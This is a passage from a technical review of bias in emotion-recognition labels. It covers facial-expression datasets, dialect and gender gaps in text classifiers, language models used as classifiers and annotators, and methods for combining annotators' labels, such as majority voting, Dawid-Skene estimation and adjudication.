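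Retraining only the final layer, which turns the features a network has extracted into a named emotion, recovered much of the lost accuracy. When the layer was trained on some of the children and tested on others, accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. But a layer retrained on some collections of children's photographs barely improved accuracy on another collection, and for two of the models it reduced accuracy. Some of the gain must therefore come from learning characteristics specific to one collection.

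For age, labels and models do err in the same direction. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) found that their baseline model mistook neutral expressions for sadness or anger more often in older faces. They think wrinkles and folds are the likely cause. Chen and Joo found that when only the lip corners were raised, AffectNet's human annotators labeled 70.5% of people under 40 as happy, compared with 58.4% of people over 40. This doesn't show that the models learned this pattern from annotators, because wrinkles could mislead annotators, classifiers and OpenFace independently.

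Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, scored four web datasets on how strongly their labels vary with age, gender and race. Overall scores ranged only from 27.9% for Fer2013 to 30.4% for AffectNet. The score rises both when annotators favour a group and when the photographs themselves are uneven, so it can't separate the two causes. Of the seven model types they compared, the transformer-based ViT and CLIP were the most biased, though their accuracy was often as good or better. Two older convolutional networks were the least biased. A model's bias therefore isn't a direct measure of the bias in its labels.

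### False anger in African American Vernacular English

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied a real case of the dialect problem. They collected 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and scored each for features of African American Vernacular English, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). They then chose 875 tweets for labelling, about half of which had many of these features.

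Three African American speakers of the dialect and nine people who did not speak it annotated the tweets. The reference labels for the dialect-dense tweets came only from the three speakers. Usually two of them had labelled a tweet, but for about a quarter of the tweets only one had.

Among tweets that had no anger according to the reference labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 60% of the dialect-dense ones and 25% of the others. This false-anger rate also more than doubled in dialect-dense tweets for the other three strong models in the study, though from much lower levels. One of them, GPT-4o mini, missed joy four times as often in the dialect-dense tweets as in the others.

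Three people can't speak for all speakers of a dialect, and one or two labels per tweet leave room for error. Could mistakes in the reference labels explain the jump from 25% to 60%? Suppose SpanEmo really had a false-anger rate of 25% in both kinds of tweet, and detected 91% of real anger, which is its rate over the whole sample. If a share *x* of the tweets that in-group annotators called free of anger were in fact angry, the measured rate would be

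$$0.25\,(1 - x) + 0.91\,x = 0.60 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.53$$

More than half of those tweets would have to be angry after all. That is hard to believe, especially since the in-group annotators agreed well with one another on anger (kappa = 0.71).

The cut-off matters more. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever a classifier scored it at least 0.05, which is very low. A developer using 0.5 would get fewer false alarms in both kinds of tweet, but the gap in false-alarm rates between them could be wider or narrower.

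The dialect score also includes two profane features, a reclaimed racial slur and "-ass" as an intensifier ("some random-ass bar"), so high-scoring tweets are more likely to contain swearing. Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with each annotator's emotion labels. For the slur, the average association was 0.17 among in-group annotators, 0.29 among out-group annotators and 0.20 among the models. For "-ass", it was 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24. The models may therefore be reacting to swear words more than to the dialect's grammar, and might misread equally profane tweets in standard English just as badly.

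The new labels only partly support the explanation that annotators who don't speak the dialect mistake it for anger and that models learn this from them. On joy, anger and disgust, the models did agree more with out-group annotators than with in-group ones. But in-group annotators found *more* anger in the dialect-dense tweets than out-group annotators did. Only disgust followed the expected pattern, with out-group annotators marking it more often.

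A model that copied how often the out-group annotators labeled tweets as angry would therefore have predicted too little anger. It could still have learned from similar annotators to predict anger in the wrong tweets, such as those with swearing. The out-group annotators did not label the models' training data, so the comparison can only suggest how the original annotators labeled it. Language models may also have learned the link between swearing and anger in pretraining.

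### Missed emotions in men's posts

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used writers' own mood tags instead of labels from third-party annotators. They took 1,711,514 posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The 146,883 users who wrote the posts had also given their gender. The researchers sorted 16 of the mood tags into positive and negative, then measured how often a classifier mistook a negative post for a positive one or the reverse (a valence error) and how often it called an emotional post neutral (a salience error).

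In preregistered tests, all nine classifiers had significantly higher valence error rates on men's posts than on women's, for both positive and negative posts. When each mood tag was tested separately, the error rate was significantly higher for men in 115 of 144 cases and significantly higher for women in none. Nine language models, tested without preregistration, showed the same pattern.

With this many posts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so Smirnov and colleagues also estimated how much it matters. Their "bias attribution factor" is the difference in detected emotion that would appear between women and men who expressed an emotion equally often. If a classifier misses a share *e* of women's emotional posts and *e* + Δ of men's, the factor is

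$$\hat{k} = \frac{1 - e}{1 - (e + \Delta)} - 1$$

For example, if a classifier misses 40% of cases for women and 46% for men, the factor is 0.60 / 0.54 − 1, or about 11%. The researchers found factors above 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag. Averaged over classifiers, the factor ranged from 3.8% for "annoyed" to 23.7% for "excited". For comparison, they cite a 20% rise in expressions of anxiety on social media after the election of a prime minister in Spain.

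The factor compares a group of only women with a group of only men. Most studies of social media follow a mixed population over time, where the effect is much smaller. If the share of women on a forum rose from 50% to 60%, the classifier in the example would go from detecting 57% of emotional posts to 57.6%, which would look like a rise in emotion of about 1%.

Smirnov and colleagues suspect that the labels may be the cause, because human readers of a smaller dataset also misread men's descriptions more often than women's. But readers and classifiers would also make more errors on men's texts if those texts contained less information about emotion. The researchers cite evidence that men have more difficulty describing their feelings.

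Two kinds of classifier in the study help to separate these explanations. One is dictionaries, which look up words in a list of emotional ratings. They don't learn from labelled posts, so they can't inherit annotators' mistakes about men's posts, yet they also made more valence errors on men. The other is LEIA, which Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues (2023) trained on more than 6 million posts that users of a similar app had tagged with their own emotions. LEIA also did worse on men, even though no outside annotator had guessed at the emotions in its training posts.

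This makes weaker signals in men's texts the more likely main cause. Biased labels could still add to the problem in classifiers trained on readers' labels. Men and women may also use the mood tags differently. If men more often tag a gloomy post "happy" as a joke, a classifier that correctly labels the post as gloomy will be scored as wrong. The tests also treat posts as independent, although the average author wrote about twelve.

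### How directly the errors lead back to the labels

Chen and Joo's relabelling experiment gives the most direct evidence, because they changed the labels and then measured a change in the model. They also rebalanced the images, however, so the size of the labels' effect is uncertain. Dorn and colleagues' evidence is less direct, because they could compare the models' predictions with labels from two groups of annotators, but not with labels from the people who labelled the training data. The audits of race and age in faces are less direct still, since the training photographs or wrinkles could also explain the model errors they found. Smirnov and colleagues have by far the most data and the best outside measure, but the least evidence that the labels are the cause.

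A better test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could train the same network twice on the same balanced photographs, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones, and repeat this enough times to average out differences between runs. Okur and colleagues came close by training separate classifiers on Turkish and American experts' labels, but they couldn't tell which labels were more accurate.

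## Language models as classifiers and as annotators

A language model can name the emotion in a message without training on any dataset of emotion labels. In zero-shot classification, a developer writes a prompt containing an instruction, a list of emotions and the message, and the model continues the text with the most probable emotion. In few-shot classification, the developer also includes some labelled examples in the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

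The model's learned priors must then come from pretraining and from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Both contain human judgements about emotion, but no developer can look up who made them. If a model tends to classify blunt messages as angry, its developers have no table of labels to correct.

### Shuffling the labels

Adding labelled examples to the prompt may be an easy way to correct such a prior. If a model keeps classifying the warehouse team's grumbling as anger, the developer could add ten grumbling messages labelled by the team. This will work only if the labels on the examples affect the model's predictions.

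In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly prior knowledge affects the emotion labels that models give to tweets and Reddit comments. They gave each model 5, 15 or 25 examples with either their real labels or labels drawn at random from the same dataset, so a joyful tweet might be labelled "fear". A prompt with random labels still shows what the texts look like, which emotions are on the list and how common each one is, but not which emotions go with which texts. Any skill at matching them must come from earlier training, so the researchers used the predictions from these prompts as an estimate of the model's prior.

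They then compared two similarities, using the Jaccard score among other measures. It divides the number of labels that two sets share by the number that appear in either. The pull of the prior is

$$\text{pull} = J(\hat{y}_{\text{real}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{shuffled}}) - J(\hat{y}_{\text{real}},\ y)$$

where *ŷ* is the model's prediction under each kind of prompt and *y* is the dataset's label. Suppose the dataset labels a comment "anger" and "disgust". The model predicts "sadness" after shuffled examples, and "sadness" and "anger" after real ones. The real-label prediction has a similarity of 1/2 to the shuffled-label one and 1/3 to the dataset's labels, so the pull is about 0.17.

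The pull was usually positive, and it was stronger in larger models. This alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because two predictions from one model share that model's biases, while human labels include errors that no model could predict. The similarity between the two predictions would therefore tend to be higher even if the model made good use of the examples. Stronger evidence is that GPT-3.5 scored about the same with real labels as with shuffled ones. When the researchers replaced the example labels with the model's own shuffled-prompt predictions, its agreement with the labels in use almost doubled. So GPT-3.5 could follow a labelling scheme fairly well if the scheme was close to the one it already had.

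A much smaller model trained on the datasets in the ordinary way beat all the language models, by more than 50% on the Reddit comments. Reshuffling the labels often changed many predictions, which shows that the estimated priors were unstable, so it is safer to treat the shuffled-label baseline as a rough range than as a fixed expectation inside the model.

### Consensus labels and individual annotators

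The labels may have had no effect on the models because they were consensus labels. Different people annotate different texts, so one complaint can be labeled "anger" and an almost identical one "sadness", and no rule will then fit both.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested this by giving six language models the same 45 examples in the same order and changing only the labels. These were either the consensus or the labels of a single annotator. They then checked how well the predictions matched labels from the same source on new texts. On average, the consensus ranked at the 22nd percentile. (On their scale, a randomly ranked set of labels would average about the 42nd.)

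They used one dataset of emotions and one of moral judgements, and the ranks they report for each model give a less uniform picture when averaged by dataset. A rank of 1 is best:

| Dataset | Label sets compared | Consensus rank with shuffled labels | With real labels | For improvement | Middle rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Emotions | 7 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

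On moral judgements, the models matched the consensus clearly less well than they matched most individual annotators. On emotions, the consensus ranked only slightly below the middle of the individual annotators, and seeing real labels improved the models' match with it by about the average amount. The evidence that consensus labels are harder to learn from a prompt therefore comes mainly from the moral judgements.

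The language models sometimes agreed most with annotators who disagreed with the consensus. Of 24 correlations between an annotator's closeness to the consensus and the models' performance or improvement on that annotator's labels, 17 were negative, six of them significantly. A language model's labels are therefore not just a cheaper substitute for the majority view. However, the evidence is limited to eleven annotators and test sets of 71 to 100 texts, and an annotator who rarely uses most of the labels may simply be easier to predict. Even with the best individual's labels, the language models performed much worse than the trained model.

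One annotator of the moral judgements tended to choose "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure. When the prompt included this annotator's labels, F1 on "authority" rose in 11 of 12 tests, for example from 0.23 to 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. The label was also more frequent in the prompt's examples, which may explain part of the rise. Annotator bias appears in data as rigid habits like this one, and a model may pick them up from a prompt more easily than careful judgement of each case.

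Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, put the test message itself among the examples, together with its label. The model only had to repeat the label, but the more capable models often gave a different one, and did so more often for consensus labels than for individual annotators' labels. When the supplied label was random, their answers were closer to the original human label than to the random one, so the prior contains real knowledge about emotion. The researchers propose using such failures to correct datasets. This could catch misclicks, but it could also overwrite unusual readings that are correct.

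### What newer models have changed

The newest model in the two 2024 studies was GPT-4o mini. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) tested newer models on sentences labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions or "neutral". Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average F1 of 0.64, GPT-5.2 had 0.58 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.54. The best small model trained on the labels had 0.45, which reverses the 2024 ranking, where small trained models scored higher.

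Some of that reversal comes from a shortage of training data. The dataset has 1,090 sentences, only 24 of which express fear. When the researchers added sentences written by a language model and gave rare emotions more weight, a trained model's score rose to about 0.59. All ten language models did best with examples in the prompt. Without a comparison using shuffled labels, it is unclear whether the examples conveyed how these annotators label or just clarified the task.

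*When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) ran that comparison on speech, using six models that accept audio, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single example raised the share of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in the required format from 60% to 99%. But examples did little to improve accuracy on the tasks, which included recognising emotion. After shuffling the labels, the researchers concluded that the models used examples mainly to learn the format and the list of possible answers.

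One-sided examples can still overwhelm a prior. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a simple category task in which all eight examples had the same label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight examples shared a label and 0% when all eight did. A developer who gives an anger detector only angry messages as examples might therefore get "anger" for every message.

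Given no examples, recent models still differ from human annotators in a consistent direction. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how often people and models chose each of 28 labels for the same 2,000 Reddit comments. They measured the distance between the two sets of choices on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models were 0.45 to 0.59 away from the human choices, compared with 0.30 for a model trained on the dataset. Human disagreement doesn't explain the gap, because on comments where all annotators agreed, the distances were 0.31 to 0.56 for the language models and 0.10 for the trained one.

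Three of the four language models chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than the annotators did, and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. They matched people well on emotions that writers tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, but poorly on approval and realisation. These are cheap models, and the strongest models from the same makers may do better. The trained model also had an advantage because it learned from labels by the same pool of annotators.

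Zero-shot classification can protect against the quirks of a dataset. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, used Reddit posts labeled by the forum they appeared in, and 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. A leading commercial model with no training on the posts scored an F1 of 0.85 on anxiety, and a small trained model scored 0.83. When the researchers deleted the names of the conditions from the posts, scores fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. A commercial model used zero-shot dropped the least, and a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on the posts dropped the most.

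### Five runs of one model

Developers also use language models to annotate training data for other models. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) relabelled 2,530 entries from Therapist Q&A, a dataset whose two human annotators had often disagreed. They ran GPT-4 five times on each entry and kept labels that appeared in at least four runs. Agreement between runs averaged a kappa of 0.78, compared with a rough estimate of 0.18 for the human annotators.

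These two figures measure different things. Two people bring different memories and habits to an entry, so their agreement is at least some evidence that the text supports the label. Five runs of GPT-4 use the same weights and the same prompt, and differ only in random draws from the same probabilities. If GPT-4 gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9, that label will appear in at least four of five runs 92% of the time:

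$$5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 0.9^5 \approx 0.92$$

In one entry, a mother writes that her five-year-old daughter hears voices. With one prompt and setting, GPT-4 labelled the entry "personalisation" in all five runs, while GPT-4o labelled it "no distortion" in all five. These labels contradict each other, so at least one model was wrong in every run.

Agreement between runs also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature *T*, a label with probability *p_k* at temperature 1 has the probability

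$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives two labels probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, two runs will agree 58% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 84% and 16%, and two runs agree 74% of the time, although the same label is still the more likely one. Near zero, they would almost always agree. Sharma and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When they raised the temperature from 0.5 to 0.7, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for GPT-4 and from 0.63 to 0.52 for GPT-4o.

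Repeated runs help remove the random variation in a single answer, but they are a poor guide to which texts people would dispute. In Inoshita and colleagues' data, the spread of a model's answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of human labels, compared with 0.47 for the trained model. Newer training methods may make this worse. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models predicted disagreement less accurately when they used reasoning learned from rewards for verifiably correct answers.

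### Testing on labels from the same source

Sharma and colleagues also trained MentalRoBERTa, a small model, on each set of labels. Its weighted F1 for naming the main distortion was 0.38 with the human labels and 0.56 with GPT-4's. Correcting for chance gives 0.26 and 0.44, so the gain isn't just due to GPT-4 using some labels more often. They attribute the gain to a clearer training signal.

But they tested each model on labels from the source that had supplied its training labels. Suppose, in an extreme invented case, that GPT-4 labels any sentence about another person's thoughts as distorted, and that this rule is right 60% of the time. A model trained on its labels learns the rule almost perfectly and matches 95% of GPT-4's test labels. Suppose human annotators are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes at random, and that a model trained on their labels learns to be right 90%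 of the time. If all these errors are independent, the results are

| Training labels | Match with test labels from the same source | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% |
| Human | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% | 90% |

The worse model gets the better score because a simple mistake is easier to learn than a random one. GPT-4's real labels may well be better than in this example, and the human ones worse, but the F1 scores can't show which are better. A fairer test would score both models against the same labels from a third source. If developers treat the higher score as proof of quality and train later models on GPT-4's labels, they also risk feedback loops that can enlarge a bias.

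Sharma and colleagues asked three psychology experts, one of them a co-author, to compare the labels on 101 entries where GPT-4 and the human annotators differed. The experts didn't know which label came from which source. Their choices were split almost evenly between the two sources, and they agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.20. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases. With so little agreement, the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference in label quality.

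In one of the disputed entries, a young woman writes that she is in a physically and mentally abusive marriage and can no longer tolerate it. The human label was overgeneralisation, while GPT-4 chose emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. These count as a disagreement, although both label her account as distorted. Sharma and colleagues note that many entries describe events rather than thoughts.

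### Whose judgements the labels match

A model's labels could also favour some groups of people over others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The estimated chance that a model agreed with an annotator ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups defined by gender, race and education. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the two toxicity datasets. How much annotators disagreed about a text was a far better predictor than demographic group of whether a model would match any one of them.

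This is good evidence against a large, general tilt towards one group, but weaker evidence about particular kinds of text. Suppose 5% of messages are in a dialect, and a model agrees with speakers of that dialect 40 percentage points less often than with other annotators, but only on those messages. The overall gap would be just two points. Within each dataset, the three models also mostly tilted towards the same groups, so pooling models from different companies may not cancel the tilt.

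A model can also be more accurate than the annotators. In Li and colleagues' study, language models matched writers' own emotion labels better than human readers did. Agreement with any group of annotators therefore shows whose perceptions a model's labels resemble, but not whether the labels capture what the writer felt.

### The language of the prompt

The same model can also label the same content differently in two languages. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B matched English and Chinese prompts. They first had the models answer questionnaires that measure stigma towards mental illness, and Chinese prompts produced higher stigma scores on nearly all of them. On a five-point scale of how ashamed a person would feel about seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

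The significance tests on these questionnaires should be read with some caution. Xu and Hu asked each question 100 times at temperature zero, which yields nearly identical answers, and the tests appear to treat each answer as a separate observation. That would explain why a difference of 0.05 points on a 28-question scale was statistically significant.

Their classification tests avoid this problem by using one majority answer per item. Qwen3 detected 55% of the conversations with stigmatising content in English but 44% in Chinese, and GPT-4o detected 47% and 43%. False alarms were rare in both languages. When the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts, GPT-4o underestimated it in 43 posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17.

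A classifier trained on labels from a model with a gap like Qwen3's could have an even larger gap between the languages. If the misses were spread evenly, a Chinese conversation that was certainly stigmatising would have only a 44% chance of being labelled as such. A classifier with a 50% cut-off would then never detect stigma in Chinese, though it still could in English. In practice, the misses are probably concentrated in subtle cases, so the effect would be milder.

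Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have learned different attitudes from text in each language. Translation could also contribute, because the correct labels were assigned to the English originals and a translated post may sound milder. The pattern was broadly similar with a different translation method, so translation is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Telling a model about a person's culture seems to have less effect. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked five models to choose likely symptoms for a person with depression from one of six countries. Clinical studies find that patients in many East Asian settings report more bodily symptoms, such as fatigue, while Western patients report more emotional ones. With English prompts, the models reproduced this difference in only 3 of 30 settings. They mostly chose the same few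 symptoms regardless of country. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the choices closer to the clinical pattern in half of the settings, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one model, and GPT-4o's choices moved further from the pattern.

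## How consensus labels are made and which errors they remove

Developers combine people's labels by counting votes, weighting votes, or having annotators discuss the items they disagree on. Labels from five people can be much more useful than labels from five runs of one language model, if the people make different mistakes.

### Majority voting

When five annotators each mislabel 20% of messages independently, the majority label is wrong on only 5.8%. That is the chance that three, four or all five of them err on the same message:

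$$10 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8^2 + 5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 5.8\%$$

The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three annotators err, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick which four err. With eleven such annotators, the figure falls to 1.2%.

The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so one annotator's mistake on a message doesn't make the others more likely to make it too. If three of the five always settle on an answer together, that answer wins every vote, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single annotator.

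Annotators must also do better than chance. If they get a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. With a longer list of labels, the right one only has to be chosen more often than any single wrong one, so annotators who pick the right emotion 40% of the time are accurate enough if their mistakes are spread across the other labels. But they have to be accurate enough on each kind of message. People who are right about 80% of messages overall may be wrong about most of the sarcastic ones, and voting makes the labels on those worse.

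Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, measured the gain on emotion ratings. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to score 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 on six emotions. Each headline got ten ratings per emotion, and six experts had already rated the same headlines. The table shows how closely the ratings correlated with the average of five experts, where 1 is a perfect match:

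| Emotion | One expert | Ten workers, averaged | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.67 | 4 |

A single worker averaged only 0.42, so most of the gain came from the first few extra people. The standard formula for averaging *n* equally good raters gives a rough idea of where it stops:

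$$r_n = r_1 \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

Here *r*₁ is one rater's correlation with the experts and ρ (rho) is the raters' correlation with one another. A ρ of 0.32 fits the averages for both four and ten workers. At that value, averaging even an unlimited number of workers would give a correlation with the experts of only about 0.74. Some of the remaining gap comes from noise in the experts' own ratings. Some may come from the workers as a group reading headlines differently from the experts, which hiring more workers wouldn't change.

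### Estimating each annotator's errors

Majority voting counts a careless annotator's vote as much as a careful one's. A weighted vote can fix this by giving each annotator a weight such as log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and zero for someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions. But measuring accuracy normally requires the correct labels, which the developer is trying to find.

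Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a way around this for errors in patient records. Their algorithm estimates the labels and the annotators' errors together:

1. Use the votes as a first guess at the correct labels.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gives each label when the guess is "anger", when it is "sadness", and so on. These rates form the annotator's error table.
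3. Use the error tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. In the notation of Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the probability that an item's true label *z* is *k*, given the labels *y* from *J* annotators, is

$$P(z = k \mid y_1, \dots, y_J) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

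where π_k is how common label *k* is, and θ is the rate at which annotator *j* gives the label *y_j* to items whose true label is *k*. Multiplying the rates together is only valid if the annotators' errors are independent.

In an invented example, five annotators label 100 messages, and E overuses "anger". The majority label is "anger" for 30 messages and "no anger" for 70. Comparing each annotator with the majority gives these error tables:

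| Annotator | Says "anger" when the majority does | Says "anger" when the majority doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D (each) | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 |
| E | 29 of 30 | 35 of 70 |

Now take a message that A, B and E label "anger" and C and D label "no anger". The majority label is "anger", by three votes to two. To recalculate it, start with odds of anger of 30 to 70. A is nine times as likely to say "anger" about an angry message as about a calm one (0.9 against 0.1), so A's vote multiplies the odds by 9, and so does B's. C's and D's votes each divide them by 9. E's vote multiplies them by only 0.967 / 0.5, or 1.93:

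$$\frac{30}{70} \times 9 \times 9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \times 1.93 \approx 0.83$$

Odds of 0.83 equal a 45% probability of anger, so the label changes to "no anger" after one round. If E had the same error table as the others, the probability would have been 79%. In the next round, the algorithm counts this message as 0.45 of an angry message and 0.55 of a non-angry one when it recalculates the error tables.

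The algorithm discounts only some of E's labels. A "no anger" label from E lowers the odds of anger by a factor of 15, compared with 9 for the other annotators, because E so rarely gives that label to an angry message. A single accuracy score for E would not capture this difference.

E's habit counts as an error only because the other four annotators don't share it. If they did, "anger" would have won the vote on those messages, and E's error table would show almost no errors.

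Error tables also need a lot of data. A table for eight emotions contains 56 separate rates per annotator, and one for 28 labels contains 756, but many crowd workers label only a few dozen items. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that the full model often overfits small datasets. Pullin and colleagues' software reduces the problem by starting each row of the table as if the annotator had already given about eight ratings, 60% of them correct.

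How much Dawid and Skene's algorithm improves on plain voting depends on the annotators. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) compared the two methods on questions with known answers. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the algorithm was slightly less accurate than voting with two labels per item (75.7% against 76.9%) but more accurate with five (89.9% against 84.5%). Some of the busiest workers on that task were right only about half the time, so there was much to gain from giving their labels less weight. On a set of sentiment labels, the algorithm was only half a percentage point more accurate than voting with five labels per item.

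The gain on emotion ratings was also small. Snow and colleagues used the experts' ratings to estimate how far each worker tended to rate too high or too low, and corrected for it. This improved the correlation with the experts by an average of 0.6%, while a similar correction raised accuracy on the sentence task by 4%. Averaging may already have diluted most personal habits. Disagreements about emotion may also depend more on the headline than on consistent personal habits, which would leave little for an error table to correct.

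### Discussion among annotators

Votes and error tables use only the labels. Annotators who discuss an item can also exchange reasons, and one may point out a word that the others missed. Reviewing disputed items to settle on a final label is called adjudication.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested which disagreements discussion can settle. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two. The other was to decide, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers who disagreed explained their labels in a small group chat, then each privately chose a final label, with "irresolvable" as an option.

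Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. The odds of agreement in a group where everyone blamed personal taste were about a ninth of the odds in a group where nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some groups may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree. Workers who reached agreement often said that someone had pointed out an overlooked detail or a false assumption, or that they had gone back to the definition.

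Discussion also made the labels more accurate on the 25 sentences about people and places that had official answers. Workers who looked at an item again without discussion showed no detectable improvement, even when they could see how the others had voted, though only about 25 people took part in each of these comparisons. The sarcastic reviews had no official answers, so the experiment can't show whether discussion improved those labels or only made them more uniform.

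When workers blamed a disagreement on missing context but still resolved it, they were more likely to agree on the correct answer. This may be because their instructions told them not to guess at facts outside the sentence, so one worker could correct another who had guessed. The same rule would help annotators agree about the warehouse message, but they still wouldn't know about the joke the warehouse worker was answering.

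Supplying missing information might prevent some disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' ratings of answers from medical AI systems. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that the doctors would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. However, these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

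Experts can remain divided even with detailed guidelines. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues had 36 sleep technologists, in panels of three, assign 30-second stretches of sleep recordings to one of five stages. The panels disagreed on 44% of the 10,349 stretches. After three rounds of review, in which the technologists had to cite a rule from the guidelines for each decision, 37% of the disputes were still unresolved. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement over whether a feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. Two clinicians who read the same guidelines could similarly disagree about whether a patient's message sounds certain or tentative.

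Agreement can also come from deference. In pilot sessions for the sleep study, three technologists discussed cases in person and by video, and the researchers noticed that the discussion sometimes favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. They didn't measure the effect, and three people are too few to show how common it is. Because of what they saw, they hid everyone's identity and background in the main study. There, panels that mixed more and less experienced members had about 1.8 times the odds of leaving a dispute unresolved, which suggests that the less experienced members didn't simply give way when they couldn't tell who was senior.

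The crowd workers' discussions give mixed evidence about dominance. Groups in which one member wrote much more than another were more likely to agree, and their agreed answers were more likely to be correct. Perhaps the person who wrote the most had often spotted the decisive detail. When two workers faced one dissenter, the group adopted the majority's label about half the time, which the researchers took as evidence that members weren't just following the majority. But the other half includes unresolved cases as well as those the dissenter won, so this result doesn't show that dissenters were as persuasive as majorities.

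*Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* recommends that committees ruling on diagnoses in clinical studies have as many members as feasible, and that members work as independently as possible and be able to record uncertainty instead of forcing a choice. Annotation projects can follow the same advice by collecting everyone's labels before any discussion and keeping them afterwards. Developers need these original labels to measure how much the discussion changed and to train models on individual annotators' judgments.

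### The errors that consensus removes

Consensus works well against slips, careless annotators, individual habits and unclear definitions.

Slips are the easiest errors to remove, and experts make them too. In another of Snow and colleagues' tasks, ten workers labeled each sentence with the sense of "president" it used. Their majority differed from the official label in only one of 177 sentences, which was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The official label there was "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers had rejected it.

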